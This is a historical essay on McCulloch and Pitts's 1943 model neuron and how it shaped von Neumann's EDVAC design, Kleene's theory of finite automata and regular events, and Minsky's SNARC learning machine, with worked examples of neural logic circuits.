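# Warren McCulloch's influence on von Neumann, Minsky and the lineage of neural network AI

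## The model neuron of 1943

Warren McCulloch (1898–1969) was an American neurophysiologist and psychiatrist. Walter Pitts (1923–1969) was a self-taught logician who attended classes at the University of Chicago without registering as a student. In 1943 they published a theory of the brain as a net of on-off units whose firings stand for statements that are true or false. Neurophysiologists mostly ignored the theory, but people who built machines or theorised about them used it. John von Neumann drew on it in 1945 to describe the circuits of an electronic computer, and Stephen Kleene used it to develop a theory of finite automata (abstract machines with a fixed number of states). Marvin Minsky and Frank Rosenblatt, both early builders of machines that learn, worked with nets of similar units. Histories of neural networks now often begin with the 1943 paper.

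McCulloch and Pitts (1943) based their theory in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* on a comparison between neurons and statements in logic. They reasoned that a neuron either fires or stays silent, much as a statement is either true or false, so logical notation can describe which neurons make which others fire.

### Who brought what

McCulloch had been looking for something like this for twenty years. In his lecture *What Is a Number, that a Man May Know It* (McCulloch, 1960), he recalled trying in 1923 to invent a "least psychic event", which he called the psychon. It had to be so simple that it either happened or did not, and it had to imply its own earlier cause and combine with other psychons into more complicated propositions. In 1929 it occurred to him that neural impulses fitted this description.

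McCulloch could not work out how to handle closed loops of neurons, in which activity returns to where it started. He suspected that such loops were behind epilepsy, tremor and memory. But if every event implies its cause, a loop seems to make an event the cause of itself. In *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics*, he recalled his objection from around 1930 that "one cannot be one's own ancestor".

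McCulloch met Pitts in Chicago in 1941. Pitts was about seventeen and already working on activity in closed loops. He had learned a rigorous notation from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, and he knew modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, which suits anything that repeats after a fixed number of steps. By McCulloch's account, Pitts did the hard mathematics. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, thinks the decision to use logic and computation probably came from McCulloch, because nothing Pitts had published alone treated the brain as a logical machine. That seems right. McCulloch described neurons in logical terms in letters from 1942 and 1943, though the only evidence for his psychons of the 1920s is what he wrote decades later.

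Chicago already had a group working on the mathematics of neurons, led by Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist from Ukraine. The group modelled idealised cells in the way physicists study ideal fluids. According to Abraham (2002), in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, Rashevsky supposed that a stimulated nerve fibre develops an exciting and an inhibiting substance, and he wrote differential equations for the amounts of each. Everything in these models varied continuously. His colleague Alston Householder worked out the steady activity into which a network settles under constant stimulation. Pitts, who had joined the group by 1940, extended this to activity that has not yet settled. He also assumed that every fibre in a circuit takes the same time to pass on a signal, and posed the "inverse" problem of constructing a network that has a given pattern of activity over time.

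The 1943 paper keeps the equal time step and the inverse problem, and it appeared in Rashevsky's journal. Piccinini argues that it was new in replacing differential equations with logic and in using Alan Turing's mathematical notion of computation. The paper's three references are all works of logic. Abraham notes that the engineer Claude Shannon had already shown independently, in 1938, that logic describes electrical switches.

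### The assumptions and the firing rule

McCulloch and Pitts made five assumptions about neurons:

1. A neuron's activity is all-or-none.
2. A fixed number of synapses (the junctions through which one neuron acts on another) must be active at nearly the same moment to make a neuron fire. This number does not depend on what the neuron did before or on where the synapses sit.
3. The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
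4. A single active inhibitory synapse absolutely prevents the neuron from firing at that time.
5. The structure of the net does not change.

The third assumption lets time run in equal steps, each one synaptic delay long, or a little over half a millisecond in a real neuron. The others then give a rule for the idealised unit that people now call the McCulloch–Pitts neuron. Let N(t) be 1 if the unit fires at step t and 0 if it does not. Let x₁ … xₙ be its excitatory inputs and y₁ … yₘ its inhibitory inputs, each likewise 1 or 0. The threshold θ is the smallest number of active excitatory inputs that makes the unit fire. Then:

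N(t) = 1 if x₁(t−1) + … + xₙ(t−1) ≥ θ and every y(t−1) = 0;

N(t) = 0 otherwise.

(The original formula requires the sum to *exceed* the threshold, so its θ is one lower for the same unit. Nothing else depends on this.)

The unit counts its active excitatory inputs, each of which adds one to the total. The inputs have no weights, which are adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. A neuron may count two or three times by forming that many synapses on the same target, but this wiring is fixed. A single active inhibitory input prevents the unit from firing, however many excitatory inputs are active, whereas a negative weight would only subtract from the total.

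McCulloch and Pitts knew that their model neuron was much simpler than a real nerve cell. McCulloch wrote that they had made their formal neurons "deliberately as impoverished as possible", and their friend Lettvin said in *Warren and Walter* that McCulloch knew the theory was "not even a caricature of any existing nervous process". But McCulloch and Pitts argued that some of the simplification did not affect what nets can do. Experiments had not settled whether inhibition blocks a neuron outright or only raises its threshold, so the paper proves that for any net of one kind there is a net of the other kind that gives the same results, though perhaps a few steps later.

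### Logic from single units

A unit with two excitatory inputs, A and B, and a threshold θ of 2 fires only when both inputs were active one step earlier, which is logical AND. With θ = 1, either input suffices, which is OR. If A is excitatory, B is inhibitory and θ = 1, the unit fires when A was active and B was not, which is A AND NOT B. A unit with a single excitatory input and θ = 1 repeats the signal one step later. In the paper's own diagrams, every unit needs two active synapses to fire, and the number of synapses from each input varies instead of the threshold. For OR, each input makes two synapses.

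The paper proves that every net without loops has a formula, built from AND, OR, AND NOT and delay, that describes when each unit fires. It also proves that every such formula is satisfied by some net, and in fact by indefinitely many differently wired ones. The formulas use AND NOT rather than plain NOT because a net at rest stays at rest, which rules out any formula that is true when all its inputs are silent. Plain "NOT A" would need another unit that is always firing.

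A single unit cannot compute "exactly one of A and B", which is why nets need several units. The unit would have to fire when only A is active, so A would have to reach the threshold unaided and could not be inhibitory. The same goes for B. But then A and B together would also reach the threshold, and since neither inhibits the unit, it would fire when it should not. McCulloch later stated that threshold devices in general can compute fourteen of the sixteen possible functions of two inputs, all but this one and its opposite, "both or neither".

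Three units are enough to compute exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of A and B is true. Unit C computes A AND NOT B, unit D computes B AND NOT A, and unit E computes C OR D. This net is not among the 1943 paper's diagrams, but it uses only parts shown in them.

| A at t−2 | B at t−2 | C at t−1 | D at t−1 | E at t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
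| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output appears two steps after the inputs, one step for each layer of units. The net can still take a new pair of inputs at every step, because C and D process the next pair while E processes their previous result.

McCulloch and Pitts chose an example from perception. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment can feel hot, while one held there longer feels only cold. Let unit 1 be a heat receptor, unit 2 a cold receptor, and units 3 and 4 the neurons whose firing goes with the sensations of heat and cold. The paper requires that

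N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) OR [N₂(t−3) AND NOT N₂(t−2)];

N₄(t) = N₂(t−2) AND N₂(t−1).

So two cold pulses in a row produce a sensation of cold, and a cold pulse followed by none produces a sensation of heat. A delay unit stores the previous cold pulse, an AND unit and an AND NOT unit compare it with the present one, and an OR unit adds the ordinary route from the heat receptor. Taken literally, the formula also makes the heat neuron fire once after a long application of cold, three steps after the last pulse. The net therefore produces no heat at the start of a long application but a brief sensation of heat at the end, which does not quite match the illusion described. McCulloch and Pitts offered the net as one possible mechanism and pointed out that other nets would produce the same illusion if the receptors worked differently.

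### Nets with circles

A "circle" is a closed path along which a signal can return to the unit it came from. The smallest one is a unit that excites itself. Give unit M a threshold of 1 and two excitatory inputs, A and M's own output:

M(t) = A(t−1) OR M(t−1).

If A fires once, at step 3, M fires at step 4. That firing makes M fire again at step 5, and so on until an inhibitory input stops it. Without such inhibition, M is active at time t exactly when A was active at some earlier time. In logic this is an existential statement, "there was a time when A fired", which AND, OR and NOT alone cannot express for a past of unlimited length. M's activity shows that A fired, but not when or how often. McCulloch and Pitts drew a philosophical conclusion from this loss of information, writing that our knowledge of the world is "indefinite as to time".

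Giving each firing a time also resolves the ancestor puzzle, because M's firing at step 4 causes its firing at step 5, and these are different events. Pitts's arithmetic of remainders applies to larger rings. A pulse travelling round five units reaches each one every fifth step, so whether a given unit fires at step t depends on the remainder when t is divided by 5. For nets with loops in any arrangement, McCulloch and Pitts identified a smallest set of units whose removal would break every loop. A set of p units has 2ᵖ on-off patterns, and the task is then to state how each pattern, together with the inputs, leads to the next. They conceded that they had presented this part "very sketchily".

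"A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity" discusses computation in only one passage. In 1936 Turing had described an abstract computer, now called a Turing machine. It has a finite control that moves along an unlimited tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. Turing argued that such a machine can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. McCulloch and Pitts claimed that a net equipped with a tape, scanners to read it and a means of acting on it can compute every number a Turing machine can, and no others. Nets with circles but no tape can compute only some of those numbers. McCulloch and Pitts called these results "easily shown" and left out the proofs. They also thought the results gave Turing's definition of computability a "psychological justification", since the definition would then cover whatever an organism can compute.

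Lettvin must have been wrong when he recalled that neither man knew of Turing's work at the time, because the passage names the Turing machine. Piccinini adds that in 1948 McCulloch credited Turing's paper with pointing him in the right direction.

### Learning in a net that does not change

The fifth assumption looks like the most damaging one, since animals learn and McCulloch and Pitts took learning to be a lasting change in the net. They answered with another equivalence theorem: "Alterable synapses can be replaced by circles." Suppose a connection from unit 1 to unit 3 has no effect at first, but becomes permanently effective once unit 1 fires together with unit 2, which already excites unit 3. Unit 1 might stand for a bell, unit 2 for food and unit 3 for salivation. A net with fixed wiring can do the same. One unit detects when 1 and 2 fire together and switches on a self-exciting unit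 like M. From then on, the self-exciting unit and unit 1 together are enough to fire unit 3. In the paper's formula, unit 3 fires at time t if unit 2 fired at t−1, or if unit 1 fired at t−1 and units 1 and 2 had fired together at some earlier time.

A net that learns can give the same responses as a fixed net that only remembers, so conclusions about what fixed nets can do also apply to nets that change. McCulloch and Pitts stressed that they did not consider this formal equivalence "a factual explanation". They described learning in a real brain as "an enduring change which can survive sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma", whereas a pulse going round a loop lasts only until a unit in the loop fails to fire.

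The substitution also requires extra wiring. The fixed net must already contain a detector and a loop for every association it might make, so whoever designs it has to know in advance what there is to learn. McCulloch and Pitts considered only one rule of change, that firing together makes an inactive connection active, and they introduced it only to prove that a fixed net could replace it.

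## Von Neumann's 1945 report on the EDVAC computer

John von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-born mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He had published on the foundations of logic in the 1920s, and his wartime work on explosives required very long calculations. In 1944 he heard about the ENIAC, an electronic computer that a team was building at the University of Pennsylvania. Its operators would have to reroute cables and throw switches for every new problem. Two of the ENIAC's designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, were already planning a more flexible successor, the EDVAC, and von Neumann became an adviser to the project.

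By the end of April 1945 von Neumann had sent a draft design to Herman Goldstine, his closest collaborator in the group. Goldstine had it typed and circulated it in June with von Neumann as sole author. *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (von Neumann, 1945) divided the machine into an arithmetic part, a control part, a memory, an input and an output. The memory would hold both the instructions and the numbers for a problem. Most computers since have followed this plan, now called the von Neumann architecture. Historians disagree about how much of it came from Eckert and Mauchly. The report cites only one publication, McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper.

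### How von Neumann came to the paper

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced von Neumann to the paper. Wiener later founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In January 1945 Wiener, von Neumann and Howard Aiken, who had built a computer at Harvard, called a meeting on computing machines, control devices and the nervous system. They invited McCulloch, Pitts and other brain researchers, mathematicians and statisticians, and von Neumann spoke about computing machines on the first day. The participants planned a "Teleological Society" and formed working groups, but plans for a second meeting lapsed. From 1946 the discussion continued at the Macy conferences, which McCulloch helped organise.

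Von Neumann may have been designing circuits out of model neurons before the January meeting. His handwritten notes from Los Alamos contain three adders drawn as nets of 4, 5 and 14 neurons. An earlier page of the notes is dated 2 December 1944, though he could have drawn the adders later. He had certainly drawn them by 23 March 1945, when he proposed matching adders at a project meeting, according to the minutes.

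### From neuron to E-element

In section 4 of the report, von Neumann wrote that every digital machine contains elements that behave like relays. Such an element has distinct states and, when stimulated, can send stimuli of the same strength to several others, because it draws its energy from a source other than the stimulus. He observed that neurons "are definitely elements in the above sense". Like McCulloch and Pitts, he gave them all-or-none firing, absolute inhibition and a fixed delay.

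Von Neumann then cited the 1943 paper, misspelling McCulloch as "MacCulloch", and said he would follow it in ignoring the more complicated behaviour of neurons. His list of things to ignore begins with thresholds, although they are part of McCulloch and Pitts's model. He brought them back in the next sentence, for neurons that need two or three simultaneous stimuli to fire.

In Section 6, von Neumann explains why he used model neurons in a report about a vacuum-tube computer. Describing real tubes would have forced him to settle questions of radio engineering while the whole plan of the machine was still open. He wanted a hypothetical element that worked much like a tube but that he could discuss without electromagnetic detail. He based this element on the model neuron and called it the E-element. He insisted that the simplification was "only temporary, only a transient standpoint". Once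 the plan was settled, engineers would have to reconsider the elements as real electronics.

| | McCulloch–Pitts neuron | E-element |
|---|---|---|
| Output | All or none | All or none |
| Inhibition | One active inhibitory input blocks firing | The same |
| Threshold | Any fixed number | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Delay | One synaptic delay, a little over half a millisecond | τ, about a microsecond, or 2τ |
| Timing | Equal steps by assumption | Equal steps imposed by a central clock |
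| Physical form | A nerve cell | Usually one or two vacuum tubes |

The clock emits a short pulse once every interval τ. When an E-element fires, it opens a gate that lets a clock pulse through. Even if the gate opens a little early or late, the pulse leaves on time. McCulloch and Pitts had assumed that all neurons keep in step. Von Neumann presumed that the nervous system does not work this way, but he added the clock to keep the elements of his machine in step.

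Von Neumann also ignored the time that signals take to travel along a line. He pointed out that this would be unsound for a nervous system, where a signal can take longer to travel along a nerve fibre than to cross a synapse. But an electrical pulse travels 300 metres in a microsecond, and the wires in the machine would be much shorter than that, so in this respect the model neuron fitted the computer better than the brain.

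Von Neumann credited McCulloch and Pitts with showing that most of these elements can be built out of one another. For instance, two ordinary elements in a row do the same as one element with a double delay. But he thought counting the double-delay element as two would be misleading, since it would need hardly more tubes than one ordinary element. He estimated about two tubes per element, which allowed for amplifying and reshaping the pulses.

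Eckert may have influenced that allowance. Arthur Burks, a member of the ENIAC team, recalled von Neumann saying he could build an adder with five tubes. Eckert said it would take at least ten. Von Neumann drew his circuit, and the engineers agreed that the logic was correct but explained that one tube would not have enough power to drive the next in time. Von Neumann conceded that it took "5 tubes for logic and 5 tubes for electronics".

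### The adder

The adder in the report has four E-elements. The two numbers being added arrive on separate lines, one binary digit per time step, lowest digit first. A pulse stands for 1 and no pulse for 0. Three of the elements, here called T1, T2 and T3 after their thresholds, each receive the two current digits and the carry from the previous step. T1 fires if at least one input is active, T2 if at least two are, and T3 only if all three are.

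T2 produces the carry. Its pulse returns to the inputs of all three elements one step later, as the next pair of digits arrives. This makes the adder what McCulloch and Pitts called a net with circles.

The sum digit should be 1 when the number of active inputs is odd. The fourth element detects a single active input. It receives an excitatory line from T1 and an inhibitory line from T2, so it fires when T1 fires alone. When three inputs are active, T2 also fires and blocks the fourth element absolutely, so T3 sends its pulse straight to the output line. T3 has a double delay so that its pulse comes out when the fourth element's would have.

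Adding 011 and 001 (3 + 1) goes as follows:

| Step | Digit of 011 | Digit of 001 | Carry in | Elements that fire | Sum digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | T1, T2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | T1, T2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | T1 | 1 | 0 |

The sum digits come out as 0, 0, 1, each two delays after the digits that produced it. Written in the usual order, they make 100, which is 4. T3 does not fire in this example, but it would at the second step of 011 + 011, where both digits and the carry are 1, giving a sum digit of 1 and a carry of 1.

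Von Neumann gave each finished network a block symbol, which showed its inputs and outputs but not its wiring, and then used the block in larger networks. The multiplier, for example, contains the adder as one block. The 1943 paper has no such shorthand, and its diagrams show only small nets.

### How deep the influence went

Von Neumann based the report's main design decisions on grounds other than the comparison with neurons. He argued for binary arithmetic first from the properties of vacuum tubes. A tube either passes current or does not, and circuits with two stable states are much simpler than circuits with more, so two-valued digits are a natural choice. He added only afterward that neurons are also all-or-none, and that it was "satisfactory" that binary suited them as well. Another reason he gave was that binary multiplication needs no multiplication table.

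Von Neumann's rule of doing one operation at a time came from the speed of vacuum tubes. Multiplying two numbers of 27 binary digits means pairing each digit of one with each digit of the other, which takes 27 × 27 = 729 steps. Combining the results brings the total to between 1,000 and 1,500. With relays that take 10 milliseconds each, this would last 10 to 15 seconds, no better than a fast desk calculator. Designers of relay machines therefore carried out many steps at once, which required more equipment. Tubes that react in a microsecond could do the same steps one after another in 1 to 1.5 milliseconds. Working this way also required fewer tubes, which would make the machine more reliable. In McCulloch and Pitts's nets, by contrast, all the neurons can work at the same time. Von Neumann mentioned in passing that a human neuron takes about a millisecond to react, a thousand times as long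 as a tube, but he drew no design principle from it.

Von Neumann based the memory on a delay device that contained no E-elements, the report's idealized neurons. An E-element that excites itself can store one digit, like the memory loop McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943, and von Neumann noted that it corresponds to a real tube circuit. But storing a number of about 30 digits would have required a chain of about 30 elements, and he thought it wasteful to use 30 to 60 tubes merely to delay a signal.

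Von Neumann borrowed less from McCulloch and Pitts than his biological language suggests. He called the machine's parts "organs" and compared its input and output to sensory and motor neurons, but these comparisons do not determine how any of the parts work. The documents support only the claim that McCulloch and Pitts gave him a way to design and draw circuits before anyone had chosen the electronics.

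### Shannon, Turing and "The Logic of Pitts"

Abraham notes that some historians go further and describe the 1943 paper as integral to the design of digital computers. Piccinini specifically credits it with a technique that inspired logic design, the part of computer engineering that builds circuits for given logical functions from a few standard parts. He compares McCulloch and Pitts's small nets to today's logic gates. His account fits the way von Neumann worked, but it does not make the paper the only source of logic design.

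Claude Shannon set out the logic of switches in his 1937 master's thesis, published in 1938. Two switches in series pass current only if both are closed (AND), and two in parallel pass it if either is closed (OR). An engineer can therefore write a circuit as a formula, simplify the formula and build the simpler circuit. The thesis included a binary adder. McCulloch and Pitts added a standard unit with a built-in delay, so that one notation covered both what a circuit computes and when. This suited a machine in which digits travel down a line one after another. Von Neumann cited McCulloch and Pitts and not Shannon, but engineers could have arrived at logic design without the model neuron.

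A separate dispute concerns Alan Turing's influence. In 1936 Turing described a universal machine, a single Turing machine that can imitate any other by reading a description of it from its tape. The historian Leo Corry, in *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers*, quotes Jack Copeland and his collaborators, who hold that von Neumann and Turing both set out in 1945 to build a practical electronic form of this machine. Corry sees no direct path from the 1936 paper to the computers of the 1940s. He agrees with Thomas Haigh and others that Turing's ideas were at most one additional input into work that was mostly engineering. The EDVAC report does not mention Turing, but it cites a paper by McCulloch and Pitts that names his machine, so his ideas could have reached the report through them.

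A typescript of three lectures by von Neumann, headed "High Speed Computing", shows that he knew Turing's work well. He begins the third lecture by calling the development of a computing machine "a problem in logic", and presents two systems of logic that one could use for it. One is Turing's, and von Neumann explains the universal machine clearly. The other, "The Logic of Pitts", takes up more than twice as much space. He says a circuit of vacuum tubes could imitate Pitts's idealised neuron, and draws a chain of neurons for memory, a binary adder and a counter. The lecture breaks off before he reaches the control of the machine, which he had named as the main unsolved problem.

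Those who see Turing's influence in the report read the two halves of the lecture together. They argue that Turing supplied the idea of a fixed control mechanism that obeys any instructions placed in memory, and that McCulloch and Pitts supplied the parts for building both this mechanism and the arithmetic circuits. Sceptics reply that von Neumann used Turing's machine only to introduce the theory of computation, and that the neuron notation was a convenient way to describe digital logic, not a source of the architecture.

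The two sides also disagree about the date of the lecture. One dates it to the summer or autumn of 1945, after the report, and the other dates its content to the months before. The lecture's five-neuron adder also appears in the Los Alamos notes, which suggests an early date for that design, but von Neumann could have reused it later. The date matters less for assessing McCulloch and Pitts's influence, since the report itself shows what von Neumann took from them. Even in the account that gives logic the largest role, they contributed the components of the design but not its overall plan.

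Engineers did not always find the notation helpful. Calvin Mooers, who joined a Navy computer project in August 1945, recalled von Neumann discussing computer design in Pitts and McCulloch's symbols. The team was not ready for it, because the "language and concepts were not from electronics and circuits". Harry Huskey, who had to draw up the first detailed hardware designs for the EDVAC, found the report no help. But the notation did spread. Turing adopted and extended it in his computer design of 1945, and Mooers used it in 1946 to sketch a "thinking machine", until his superior told him to work on something more useful.

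### Von Neumann's later judgement

Von Neumann soon came to doubt that the model could explain the brain. On 29 November 1946 he wrote to Wiener that "Turing-cum-Pitts-and-McCulloch" had shown that a neural mechanism can carry out anything one can define constructively, and that a single mechanism can be universal. He thought this left the study of the brain worse off. If every behaviour can be produced by some net, then we can learn little from behaviour about which net the brain contains. He added that they had started with "the most complicated object under the sun", and he proposed studying viruses first.

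Von Neumann developed the criticism in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena in September 1948. He said the "remarkable theorems" of McCulloch and Pitts were probably the most significant result so far of treating neurons as black boxes with exactly specified responses. He took them to prove that a finite net can realise any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in words, so nobody could still argue that a clearly described mental function was beyond any mechanism.

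This overstates the result, since McCulloch and Pitts knew that a net without a tape can compute less than a Turing machine. For example, "Fire whenever the two input lines have carried the same number of pulses" is a clear instruction, but no finite net can follow it indefinitely. The difference between the two counts can grow without limit, and the net has only a fixed number of states to record it.

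Von Neumann's own reservations were different. One was that a net that produces some behaviour might be too large to fit inside an organism. The other was that people might not be able to give the description the theorem requires. It is easy to say how to recognise a triangle with straight sides, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides, with gaps, or marked out only by shading, and each addition lengthens the description. Recognising triangles is in turn a tiny part of the general ability to see that two things look alike. Von Neumann suggested that the simplest description of this ability might be the wiring of the visual brain. In that case there would be "no more profit" in the theorem, because one would need to know the net before writing the description used to construct it.

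He also questioned whether nerves handle numbers as the EDVAC would. A nerve that signals pressure sends pulses faster as the pressure rises, perhaps 125 a second at high pressure and 71 at a lower one, so the number is represented by a count of pulses rather than by binary digits. Expressing a number of about a million this way takes a million pulses, but only about 20 binary digits. However, a missed pulse hardly changes a count, while an error in one binary digit can ruin the result. Von Neumann knew of no case in which an organism used binary notation. In 1945 he had been pleased that binary suited both tubes and neurons. By 1948 he accepted that a nerve impulse is like a binary digit, but not that the nervous system does binary arithmetic.

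Von Neumann continued to use model neurons when he wanted to build something from simple parts. In his work on self-reproducing machines, published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, he assigned the logical operations to neurons and distinguished these operations from "muscular" functions.

His work on reliability changed the model itself. The neurons of 1943 never fail, but real neurons and tubes do. Von Neumann (1956), in *Probabilistic Logics*, took networks much like McCulloch and Pitts's and let every component make mistakes at random. An obvious remedy is to run three copies of a circuit and take a majority vote, but the component that counts the votes can fail too. Suppose that each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and that the vote-counter errs with probability ε. At least two copies are wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, so the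 final answer is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

If p and ε are both 1 per cent, this comes to about 1.03 per cent, slightly worse than a single copy. Voting can correct errors in the copies, but not in the last vote-counter. Von Neumann proposed carrying each signal on a large bundle of lines and reading it as 1 or 0 according to whether most of them were active. Extra components at each stage pushed the lines back towards agreement before errors could build up. With enough lines, and components that fail rarely enough, the network could be as reliable as its designer wanted.

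## Kleene and Minsky: nets as finite automata and as learning machines

In 1948 von Neumann had claimed that finite nets can produce any behaviour that people can describe completely. Stephen Kleene (1909–1994), an American logician who had helped to found the theory of computable functions, then worked out what such nets can do. He wrote *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (Kleene 1951) for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked for the US Air Force. Kleene asked which events a nerve net can represent by firing a particular neuron. He then asked the same about any finite automaton, which represents an event by being in one of certain states.

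Kleene used "event" to mean any property of the input so far. The input can be written as a table with one column for each input neuron and one row for each moment, using 1 for firing and 0 for silence. "Neuron 1 is firing now" and "neuron 2 has fired at some time" are both events, because each is true of some possible tables and false of others.

### Why Kleene started again

For nets without circles, Kleene mostly restated the 1943 results. He called an event "definite" if it concerns only a fixed number of recent moments, and showed that a net can signal any such event within two steps. Each unit in the first layer detects one pattern of inputs that counts as the event, and a unit in the second layer fires if any first-layer unit has fired.

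Kleene called the part of McCulloch and Pitts's paper on nets with circles "obscure" and thought he had found a counterexample to one of its formulas. In his net, a neuron P fires only if the input has fired at every moment so far and two inner neurons both fired at the start. As he read the formula, the initial firing of one well-chosen neuron should always have been enough. He allowed that he might have misunderstood, but the "apparent counterexample" discouraged him from deciphering the rest. He used their neuron and their theory of loop-free nets, but developed his own theory of nets with circles.

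Kleene needed circles because definite events make a poor model of memory. He imagined Solomon Grundy, from the nursery rhyme, burning his hand on a stove on Monday. Without circles, the memory could survive only as a signal travelling down a chain of neurons, one neuron per half-millisecond. One net would keep Grundy away from the stove on Tuesday and a partly different one on Wednesday. A memory lasting fifty years would need a chain of more than a trillion neurons. If Grundy lived longer than a signal took to travel his longest chain, he would forget one day from the beginning of his life for every extra day he lived.

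In a net with circles, a neuron that excites itself is meant to show that its input once fired, but if the past has no beginning, the neuron might always have been firing. Kleene proved that with an infinite past, nets can represent only definite events, so he gave time a first moment and specified which neurons fire then.

The starting state matters in practice too. Kleene described robots built for an imaginary navy, which should abandon ship if they smell no rats for three hours and then see land. When someone connects their batteries at a ceremony in the harbour, all the robots jump overboard three moments later, because a net that starts with every neuron silent is in the same state as one whose robot has smelled no rats for three hours. The remedy is to let one neuron fire at the start to mark the first moment.

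### Regular events

Kleene built complicated events out of definite ones with three operations:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E ∨ F | E occurs or F occurs |
| EF | F occurs, and E follows immediately |
| E*F | F occurs, and then E occurs zero or more times in a row |

He wrote the most recent event first, so his formulas run backwards in time. A regular event is any definite event, or anything built from definite events with a finite number of these operations. Let N stand for a single moment when the input fires, and I for any single moment. Then "the input has fired at some time" is I\*N, a firing followed by any number of moments. "The input has fired at least twice" is I\*NI\*N.

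Kleene asked readers to suggest a more descriptive word than "regular", but the name stayed. Textbooks now call regular events "regular languages" (Leung 2010, *Regular Languages and Finite Automata*). Kleene called the formulas "regular expressions" in the version he published in 1956. Programmers still use that name for text-search patterns, and the star still stands for repetition.

Kleene proved that nerve nets and finite automata can represent the regular events and no others. In one half of the proof, he showed how to construct a net for any regular event. For "E or F", he merged the output neurons of the two nets. For "F, then E", he used the output of F's net as an extra input to E's net, so that E counts only if F has just occurred. For repetition, he also fed the output of E's net back into this input, which creates a circle. A net may take two steps to signal an event, so if the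 event lasts only one step, its next repetition is over before the signal arrives. Kleene dealt with this by regrouping short events into longer ones.

The other half shows that whatever an automaton represents is regular. A route that starts and ends at a given state *a* consists of round trips, each passing only through other states between visits to *a*. If every set of routes through this smaller set of states is regular, then the set of round trips is regular too, and the repetition operation covers any number of them in a row. Kleene began with a single state and extended the argument one state at a time.

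Since the proof applies to every finite automaton, McCulloch–Pitts neurons can do whatever a finite number of other digital parts can do, if each part has finitely many states. McCulloch and Pitts had proved such equivalences only for particular variants of their neuron.

### A ring of three neurons

One of Kleene's examples is a net with no input. Its three neurons, L1, L2 and L3, form a ring in which each has a threshold of 1 and excites the next. At moment 1, only L1 fires.

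| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| L2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

L1 fires at moments 1, 4, 7 and so on. Kleene wrote this event as (I³)\*I⁰. Here I⁰ means "the first moment" and I³ means any three moments in a row, so L1 fires at the first moment and again after each block of three. Three neurons have eight possible on-off patterns, but the ring uses only three of them, always in the same order, so it is a finite automaton with three states.

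### An event that no net can represent

Kleene also gave an example of an event that is not regular, in which the input has fired at every perfect square so far (moments 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and at no other moment. Suppose an automaton with ten states could represent this event, and the input fires at each square up to 36 and then stops. The input is not due to fire again until moment 49, so the event still holds from moment 37 to moment 48, and the automaton must be in a state that means "yes" at each of those moments.

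Those are twelve moments, and the automaton has only ten states, so it must enter some state twice. While the input stays silent, each state determines the next, so after the first repetition the automaton keeps cycling through the same "yes" states. At moment 49 it still outputs "yes", although the pulse due at that moment has not come. An automaton with more states would fail in the same way at a later square.

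A Turing machine can check this event because it can keep count on its tape and use more tape as the numbers grow. Kleene also proved that a routine calculation can check every regular event, so a Turing machine can do everything a net can. A net without a tape is therefore strictly weaker than a Turing machine. McCulloch and Pitts had stated this in 1943 without proof, and Kleene's theorem shows exactly which events a net can check.

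Michael Rabin and Dana Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959), allowed an automaton a choice of several next states at each step and proved that this does not let it recognise any additional events. They also gave procedures for deciding questions such as whether two automata accept the same inputs. They credited McCulloch and Pitts with one of the first definitions of a finite automaton and Kleene with an important theorem about what such machines can do, but they started from unpublished work by the logician John Myhill.

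### Minsky's learning machine

Kleene's theorem also covers nets with changeable synapses like McCulloch and Pitts's, because each neuron has a finite number of states. A neuron with *r* such synapses has 2ʳ⁺¹ states, since it can be firing or silent and each synapse can be working or not. But the theorem does not show which changes would make a machine better at a task, and this was the problem that interested Marvin Minsky (1927–2016).

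Minsky studied mathematics at Harvard and then at Princeton. In *How I became interested in neural networks*, a 2011 filmed interview for the online archive Web of Stories, he recalled that he came to the subject through Rashevsky's book *Mathematical Biophysics* and knew the 1943 paper from Rashevsky's journal. He regarded the paper as a "very general theory" of how nets could simulate any machine, and he wanted a more specialised theory of nets that learn.

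In *Building my randomly wired neural network machine*, Minsky says he was designing such a net in about 1949. He built it at Harvard in the summer of 1951 with Dean Edmonds, a physics student from Princeton. They called it SNARC, for Stochastic Neural-Analog Reinforcement Calculator. The Harvard psychologist George Miller had obtained a few thousand dollars for the project. In 2011 Minsky thought the money came from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, but in a 1981 interview he had named the Office of Naval Research. The earlier recollection is perhaps more reliable because it is thirty years closer to the event, but both rest on his memory alone.

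SNARC had 40 units and was about the size of a grand piano. In *Show and tell*, another of the 2011 recordings, Minsky explained how a unit worked. A potentiometer, the component behind a volume knob, set the probability, anywhere from 0 to 1, that an incoming signal would pass through the unit. If the signal passed, it charged a capacitor, and the charge drained away over a few seconds. The capacitor served as the unit's short-term memory and the position of the knob as its long-term memory.

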